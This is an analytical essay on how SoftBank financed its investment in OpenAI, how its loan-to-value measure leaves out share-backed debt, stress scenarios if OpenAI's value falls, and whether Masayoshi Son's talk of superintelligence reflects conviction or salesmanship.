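SoftBank paid for its investment in OpenAI mostly by borrowing and partly by selling other investments. Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025) reports that SoftBank sold its whole stake in the chipmaker Nvidia for $5.83 billion in October 2025 and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI. Nvidia was already profiting enormously from AI, so the sale narrowed SoftBank's bet on AI to fewer companies. SoftBank had planned to borrow from Mizuho and other banks for the April 2025 payment.

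SoftBank Group began its 2026 payments with a bridge loan, short-term credit that a company uses while it arranges longer-term financing. In *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), it announced that JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks would lend it up to $40 billion until March 2027, without collateral. SoftBank drew $30 billion and used $20 billion of that for the April and July investments.

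SoftBank still owed $25.9 billion of this when it decided to repay everything on 15 September, six months early, as it announced in *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). That sounds like a company reducing its debt, but SoftBank mostly replaced one debt with another. According to 日本時事新聞, the money for repaying the bridge loan included:

- $11.87 billion from a new term loan
- $7.35 billion from a prepaid forward contract on all its shares in the chipmaker Intel, in which a buyer pays now for shares to be settled later
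- $5 billion from increasing a loan secured on its Arm shares

SoftBank also borrowed $10 billion in August using Vision Fund 2's OpenAI shares, and paid for the October investment with foreign-currency bonds sold in September. The group raised ¥17.2 trillion and repaid ¥9.7 trillion between April and September. Its finance costs for the half-year more than doubled to ¥791 billion, partly because it had to write off the remaining costs of arranging the bridge loan all at once. Intel's share price rose after SoftBank signed the Intel contract, and SoftBank recorded a ¥322 billion loss on the contract, although it made more than ¥1 trillion on the Intel shares themselves.

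The rating agency S&P rates SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade, so its ordinary bonds count as high-yield, or "junk". On 16 July 2026, S&P kept that rating but raised the outlook from negative to stable, according to 东方财富网's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定” 维持BB+信用评级* (2026). A stable outlook means S&P does not expect to change the rating soon. The timing suggests that Arm's share price may have helped, since SoftBank's net asset value had risen from ¥40.1 trillion to ¥72.3 trillion in the three months to June. By the end of September it had fallen to ¥59.8 trillion.

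### How SoftBank measures its debt

SoftBank limits its own borrowing by LTV, the ratio of adjusted net debt to the value of its shareholdings. The ceiling is 25% in normal times and 35% in an emergency. SoftBank restated this policy when it announced each of its two large commitments to OpenAI, and 日本時事新聞 still gave the same limits in its report on the November results. On 30 September the ratio was 15.9%, up from 13.0% three months earlier.

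The "adjusted" figure leaves out more than half of the group's net debt. SoftBank Group's *Net Asset Value per Share* (2026) gives the calculation for 30 June. SoftBank started with the whole group's net debt of ¥22.29 trillion and subtracted ¥6.03 trillion owed by businesses that finance themselves, such as Arm, the Vision Funds and SoftBank Corp. It subtracted another ¥5.45 trillion, mostly for loans and contracts backed by particular shareholdings, which left ¥10.81 trillion. Its holdings were worth ¥83.11 trillion, so its loan-to-value ratio (LTV) was 13.0%.

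SoftBank subtracts debts backed by shares from the value of those shares instead of counting them as debt. This leaves NAV unchanged but lowers LTV, because subtracting the same amount from the top and bottom of a fraction below one makes it smaller. Adding the ¥4.69 trillion of such debts in the June figures back to both raises LTV to 17.7%.

The same effect helped SoftBank in September, when it used $5 billion borrowed against Arm shares to help repay the bridge loan. It owed as much as before, but the new loan didn't count as net debt. Without that swap, LTV at the end of September would have been about 16.8%. SoftBank's method is defensible if lenders can claim only the shares and not the parent company's other assets, but LTV doesn't show shareholders how much the group has borrowed.

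### What if OpenAI lost 30% of its value?

The published September figures are enough for a rough calculation. NAV of ¥59.8 trillion and LTV of 15.9% imply holdings of about ¥71.1 trillion and net debt of ¥11.3 trillion. At ¥159 to the dollar, the OpenAI stake of $99.6 billion was worth ¥15.8 trillion. A 30% fall would therefore remove ¥4.75 trillion:

11.3 ÷ (71.1 − 4.75) = 17.0%

LTV would rise by about one percentage point and stay far below the ceiling. But SoftBank paid its last $10 billion to OpenAI the next day, using money it had already borrowed. That payment added about ¥1.6 trillion to both holdings and net debt. The table includes it and assumes nothing else changed.

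| After the October payment | Holdings (¥ trillion) | Net debt (¥ trillion) | LTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in prices | 72.7 | 12.9 | 17.7% |
| OpenAI falls by 30% | 67.5 | 12.9 | 19.1% |
| OpenAI becomes worthless | 55.3 | 12.9 | 23.3% |
| All holdings fall by 30% | 50.9 | 12.9 | 25.3% |

So SoftBank could lose its entire stake in OpenAI and still stay under its own ceiling if nothing else fell. But a collapse at OpenAI would probably hurt Arm too, because investors value Arm largely for its prospects in AI. Arm made up 60% of SoftBank's holdings in June, after the adjustment for loans. A fall of about 30% across the portfolio would break the ceiling.

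The holdings had already lost about 14% between June and September. SoftBank's own shares fell 15% on 25 November, to their lowest since July 2025, during a wider drop in AI stocks. Morningstar linked SoftBank's fall to a decline in Arm's shares and Anthropic's shaky stock-market debut. SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio (LTV) depends on Arm's share price but not on its own.

### OpenAI's price and its listing

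OpenAI has had trouble raising money at the valuation it wanted, but the lower valuation it now seeks is still well above the one in SoftBank's accounts. In September 2026 it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and it has since cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Investors had committed about $11 billion by the end of October, and some had reduced their allocations, according to reports relayed in HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). The round was still open on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

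SoftBank's figures imply that OpenAI is worth around $840 billion, if a 13% stake is worth $109.6 billion after the October payment. A completed round at $1.25 trillion would let SoftBank report a large gain, even though OpenAI had lowered its target. A 30% fall from SoftBank's current figure would value OpenAI at about $590 billion. SoftBank would still have a gain on its total investment, but the stake it bought for $30 billion in 2026 would be worth less than it paid.

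A stock-market listing would replace these estimates with a daily price. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). EconoTimes now puts the listing in the first half of 2027. When OpenAI lists, SoftBank's preferred shares will automatically become common shares. SoftBank would lose its priority in getting its money back, but it should eventually find it much easier to sell its shares or borrow against them.

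## Do observers see conviction or a sales pitch?

The journalists, investors and former insiders who have described Son mostly think he believes what he says about superintelligence. They disagree about how much he is also promoting SoftBank's shares and whether his belief makes him a better or worse investor.

According to Christian's *Insiders at SoftBank Worry Their CEO Is Getting Conned by Sam Altman*, former SoftBank insider Habib Imam told Bloomberg in 2026 that the OpenAI investment was a "bet on a worldview about AGI" and that "you can't hedge a worldview". A hedge is an investment that pays off if another one fails, so this was a warning. Christian thinks Altman turned Son into a "true believer", which can't be quite right, because Son was predicting self-programming machines five years before OpenAI existed. Gizmodo's *SoftBank Insiders Are Reportedly Worried Their CEO Keeps Falling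 for Wallet Inspectors*, which draws on the same Bloomberg report, says some insiders attribute Son's enthusiasm to regret at missing AI earlier and a wish to secure his legacy. Those are reasons to want to believe in AI, and they don't suggest that he is pretending.

Some of Son's harshest critics also think he is sincere. Constellation Research found "a dash of delusion" in the 2026 annual meeting, which implies that he believes what he says. The columnist Vincent Boland wrote of Son's "detours into mysticism" in *Japanese finance's favourite Son loses knack of picking winners*, and recalled him saying, "apparently sincerely", that SoftBank comforts people in their sorrow.

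It is harder to find anyone who thinks the mission is only a sales pitch. Meghna Chakrabarti, the host of WBUR's *The most powerful tech mogul you've never heard of* (2025), comes closest. She said she was beginning to doubt Son's integrity, and argued that people should check promises he makes with a showman's flair. Her main example was his December 2016 promise to Trump of $50 billion in American investment and 50,000 jobs. By her account, SoftBank and the Vision Fund invested nearly all the money, but nobody could count the jobs because most of the money went to private companies. SoftBank says it reached 50,000 by about 2021, though some of these were construction jobs that didn't last. This is a good reason to distrust Son's round numbers, but it is weak evidence of what he believes.

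Her guest, Lionel Barber, a former editor of the Financial Times who wrote the biography *Gambling Man*, thinks Son is both a believer and a salesman. He called Son "a great salesman" but said people had to look past that to the man, who is never satisfied and always wants the next big thing. He also said Son had been talking about AI for at least 20 years and "does tend to embellish things". Son likes to tell how, as a student, he set an alarm clock for five minutes and invented an electronic dictionary. Barber traced the device to a Berkeley physicist, Forrest Mozer, and a second scientist on the project confirmed it. Son maintains that his dispute with Mozer was a misunderstanding and that he put things right. If Barber is right, Son's stories about his past, including those about how his mission began, need support from other sources.

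At the 2024 annual meeting, Son said people often ask whether he is an investor or an entrepreneur, and he called the question foolish (愚問), according to SoftBank's transcript. He said he was both, and that the head of a large company should work out every day what each of its businesses is worth, so anyone who can't take both views is unfit for the job. He wasn't answering a charge of salesmanship, but if he regards watching share values as part of running the company, he may see no conflict in giving one speech about both the future of humanity and the value of Arm.

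### Telling shareholders that gains don't matter

Son did this in his 2024 speech. He began by saying that shareholders had come to learn whether SoftBank's shares were cheap and where the company was going. He spent the first half on the rise in NAV from ¥14 trillion to ¥34 trillion, and said he checked NAV every morning. Then he announced the mission and told shareholders that last year's ¥20 trillion gain was a rounding error (誤差) and mere money, and that they should forget about the share price.

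This sounds like indifference to money, but it also implies that far larger gains are coming. Son still had the share price in mind, too. When a shareholder later asked whether he might take SoftBank private, he complained that its assets were worth ¥34 trillion net of debt while the stock market valued the company at ¥14 trillion. He asked whether he was really such a nuisance that the value would jump to ¥30 trillion if he left, then called that a rounding error too.

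His answers about buybacks are more revealing. When a company buys its own shares well below the value of its assets, the remaining shares gain value whether or not ASI arrives. One shareholder mentioned reports that a large investor wanted a buyback, and another asked for a share split to make the stock easier to buy. Son called both matters small and promised nothing, though he pointed out that SoftBank had previously done buybacks of ¥500 billion and ¥1 trillion. Someone who cared only about the share price would have offered more. But keeping the cash also gives Son more to invest as he likes, which plenty of executives want without believing in superintelligence.

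One sign of promotion is that Son always puts SoftBank's largest holdings at the center of the mission. When he spoke about superintelligence in June 2023, Arm had already filed a draft prospectus, and the company listed that September. A year later Arm made up more than half of SoftBank's holdings, and he presented it as the core of the ASI plan. By 2026 he was calling OpenAI the key partner for AI models. The fact that he makes these announcements to shareholders is much weaker evidence, since the annual meeting is his biggest regular audience and he has said similar things at the White House and on television.

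But an investor who believes in something will also buy it, so the order of events matters. In 2024 Son said he had been ready to put ¥1 trillion into OpenAI before Microsoft's large investment, and that Altman had nearly agreed. Gizmodo reports that, by Son and Altman's own account, Son rejected Altman's first pitch in 2017 and changed his mind in 2019. So Son seems to have wanted the shares years before he had any to promote. His talk of superintelligence also became more ambitious after Arm's listing. That counts against the idea that it was just a campaign to sell the new shares, though SoftBank kept about 90% of Arm and still gained whenever the price rose.

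### A quadrillion yen and a golden goose

In his June 2026 letter, Son set a target for NAV of ¥1 quadrillion, or ¥1,000 trillion, in 2042. He insisted that "this is not about pursuing money" and that his father would scold him if it were. NAV was ¥74 trillion on 23 June, so it would have to grow 13.5-fold in 16 years:

(1,000 ÷ 74)^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 17.7% a year

Son compared this with the two previous periods of 16 years, in which growth was faster.

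| Period | Start (¥ trillion) | End (¥ trillion) | Multiple | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 2010 | 0.2 | 3 | 15 | 18.4% |
| 2010 to 2026 | 3 | 74 | 25 | 22.2% |
| 2026 to 2042 (target) | 74 | 1,000 | 13.5 | 17.7% |

The comparison makes the target look more modest than it is, because a large sum is much harder to multiply than a small one. It also uses SoftBank's market value for 1994, because the company used no NAV figure for that year, and the 2026 figure comes from a high point for Arm's shares. By the end of September, NAV had fallen to ¥59.8 trillion. Reaching the target by June 2042 from that level would require growth of about 19.6% a year.

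Son could set a ¥1 quadrillion target and still care more about the mission, since money could be a means to ASI. But the letter contains no estimate of what ASI will cost and no explanation of why it needs that much. The figure makes sense mainly as a continuation of SoftBank's past growth, which is how someone would choose a target for investors.

The letter also complains about the share price. SoftBank's market value was ¥37 trillion, a 50% discount to its net asset value (NAV). If the discount disappeared, shareholders would double their money even if the holdings didn't grow. Son responds by comparing SoftBank to a goose that lays golden eggs, with each ¥1 trillion of NAV as an egg. He argues that the goose is worth far more than the eggs people can see because it will lay more.

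At June's price, though, buyers were paying ¥0.5 for each yen of SoftBank's existing holdings (the eggs) and nothing extra for its ability to produce more (the goose). Some of the discount has nothing to do with Son's judgement, because SoftBank calculates NAV before the tax it would owe on selling, and its figure for OpenAI is an estimate. But a holding company is worth more than its holdings only if its future investments beat what shareholders could earn for themselves, and many investors evidently doubt that SoftBank's will.

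Observers doubted Son before he announced any mission. The Japan Times (2024) recounts that in 2019 the activist fund Elliott Management complained that SoftBank traded at least 50% below its net asset value because its governance was a mess. Elliott held up Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg as models, and Son replied that they were "one business guys", while he controlled the whole technology ecosystem. His 2024 figures imply a discount of 59%. Two years of talk about ASI may have helped to narrow the discount, but it is now about the same as when Elliott complained.

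### Does risking his own money prove that he believes it?

Son owns a large part of SoftBank, and he has let it depend heavily on a few companies. The finance magazine IFR put OpenAI at about 27% of SoftBank's net asset value before SoftBank committed its second $30 billion. This is reasonable evidence that he believes in AI, since an owner who privately expected it to disappoint would want to spread his risks.

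But the same facts also give him more reason to promote. Every rise in SoftBank's shares makes him richer, whatever the cause. Singh argues in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* that OpenAI's valuation now supports SoftBank's profits, NAV and ability to borrow, as well as demand for its data centers. If doubts about OpenAI spread, SoftBank could find it harder to borrow, so Son would have to sound confident even if he had doubts himself.

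Son had guaranteed roughly $1 billion so that a SoftBank fund could invest in OpenAI. Weinberg reports in *How SoftBank’s OpenAI Bet Could Benefit CEO Son* that SoftBank has released him from the guarantee, but that he will still profit personally if the fund does really well. He can now gain from this arrangement without risking a matching loss, though he could still lose a great deal through his SoftBank shares.

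His old predictions are better evidence of conviction. In 2010 he had no OpenAI shares and didn't own Arm, and predicting a machine that people would take for granted in 300 years couldn't help him sell anything. His later talk of machines overtaking people is less clear evidence, because by 2017 he was raising money for the first Vision Fund. His warning in Kyoto about the dangers of superintelligence, which Constantin reported, is a strange thing for a pure promoter to say, but it also makes the product sound powerful.

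Even if Son believes in ASI, he may not be committed to OpenAI. Matthew Brett manages a Japanese fund at Baillie Gifford whose largest holding is SoftBank, so he has an interest in its success. In Baillie Gifford's *Sonrise again* (2026), he said Son would quickly switch to a better partner than OpenAI if one emerged. Bloomberg's insiders have nearly the opposite view, that Son becomes infatuated with founders and embraces their plans for expansion. SoftBank's plan for its own AI and robotics company, which Ren covers in *OpenAI is so yesterday*, suggests Brett may be right. But with $64.6 billion in unlisted OpenAI shares, Son would find it hard to leave quickly.

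### What has conviction been worth?

Son's best investment was Alibaba. By Barber's figures, Son put in $20 million and then $80 million, and the stake grew to at least $125 billion. His most notorious failure was WeWork, an office-rental company that presented itself as a technology business. SoftBank first bought a stake in 2017 at a valuation of $21 billion, and invested again at $45 billion little more than a year later. WeWork tried and failed to go public in 2019, and eventually went bankrupt. Estimates of SoftBank's loss range from $11.5 billion in The Star's *Masayoshi Son is going big on OpenAI* (2025) to $14 billion in Book and Film Globe's *‘Gambling Man’*, so the gain on Alibaba was about nine to eleven times as large.

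Son has also made far more on Arm than he lost on WeWork. Peter Tasker wrote in Nikkei Asia's *The Rise and Fall and Rise Again of Masa Son* (2024) that the gain was two and a half times the loss, which seems much too low. Tasker also says that Arm cost $31 billion and had quintupled in value, which would make the gain about $124 billion, or roughly nine to eleven times the loss. Tasker may have counted WeWork's peak valuation of $47 billion as Son's loss.

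Son was as confident in the investments that failed as in those that succeeded, so his confidence is a poor guide to how an investment will turn out. He later spoke of his "love" for WeWork's founder, Adam Neumann, and admitted ignoring his faults. His colleagues' doubts are no better a guide. He told the 2024 meeting that most of SoftBank's own directors had opposed buying Arm, and that one outside director used to say he wouldn't pay a tenth of the price. The insiders who worry about OpenAI may be right, but their worry is weak evidence that they are.

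The Vision Funds are a fairer test of his belief in AI, because he launched them to back many companies that would benefit from it. SoftBank reported that by March 2024 the first fund had made $16.7 billion since it began and the second had lost $19.3 billion. The two funds therefore lost a combined $2.6 billion over seven years, even though Son was broadly right that AI would matter. The paper gain on OpenAI since then is many times larger than that loss, but it comes from a single company.

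Brett puts more weight on SoftBank's shares, which he says returned a bit over 18% a year during his 20 years of investing in Japan, compared with a bit over 6% for the Tokyo market. Over 20 years, money grows about 27-fold at 18% and about threefold at 6%. Brett doubts that anyone stays lucky for that long. But his 20 years begin after the dot-com crash, in which Son lost 97% or 98% of his wealth, and an investor needs a 50-fold gain to recover from a 98% loss.

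Son also has far more at stake in OpenAI than he did in Alibaba, which cost $100 million, a sum he could afford to lose. To match Alibaba's 1,250-fold gain, his $64.6 billion investment in OpenAI would have to grow to about $81 trillion. He can no longer count on one enormous success to cover several failures, because the OpenAI investment alone could lose so much.

Shuli Ren, the Bloomberg columnist who wrote the article in The Star, thinks OpenAI resembles WeWork. SoftBank invested late in both, while their valuations were rising fast. WeWork had signed long leases while its tenants could leave, and OpenAI has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing while its subscribers can cancel at any time. Its contract with Oracle alone is for $300 billion over five years from 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, as much as OpenAI expected in total revenue for 2027. OpenAI's valuation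 has risen since Ren wrote this in September 2025, but her point about its costs still holds. Son could be right about ASI and still lose money if OpenAI can't pay its bills or another company builds it first.

### Is AI a bubble?

Son's 2026 letter compares AI now to the early internet. People called that a fad too, he writes, and then Amazon, Google and Microsoft grew and reshaped industries. He says anyone who could travel back in time would invest in them, and he thinks the same is about to happen with AI. He told shareholders that talk of a bubble was an affront to AI, and three weeks later, in July, he called questions about a bubble absurd. He predicted that AI would need $5 trillion of investment a year by 2040 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*).

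The time traveller already knows which companies survived, but someone investing in 1999 had to choose among hundreds of internet companies, many of which soon failed. Even Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% before they recovered. (Microsoft is an odd example, as it was founded in 1975 and was already a giant when the web arrived.) Son could answer that he doesn't need to pick one winner because he is buying into AI models, chips, data centers and robots at once, but the Vision Funds also spread their money widely.

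The $5 trillion is a forecast of spending, and whether spending on that scale is part of a bubble depends on how much the investment earns. In Miami in early 2025, Son predicted AI "a billion x smarter", 100,000 times his usual figure for ASI. He said it would replace at least 5% of GDP within ten years, worth $9 trillion a year, so nobody should fear spending a few trillion. He called this a return, but it is closer to sales than to profit. If AI brought in $9 trillion in a year and companies invested $5 trillion, they would have $4 trillion left to cover electricity, wages and interest before anyone made money. That could still be a good business, but only if AI companies kept most of the value they created instead of losing it by cutting prices to compete.

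Son makes a better argument when he admits that a crash is possible. He told CNBC in June 2026 that AI was "probably 50x bigger than dot-com", and that electronics and cars had crashed in 1929 but then grown for another hundred years (Tangermann, 2026, *Softbank CEO Who's Invested $64 Billion in OpenAI Says It's "Blasphemy"*). On this view, a bubble may burst without proving him wrong about the technology. But an investor who has borrowed heavily has to survive until prices recover. The Dow Jones average took 25 years to return to its 1929 peak, longer than the additional 10 or 15 years Son has asked shareholders for.
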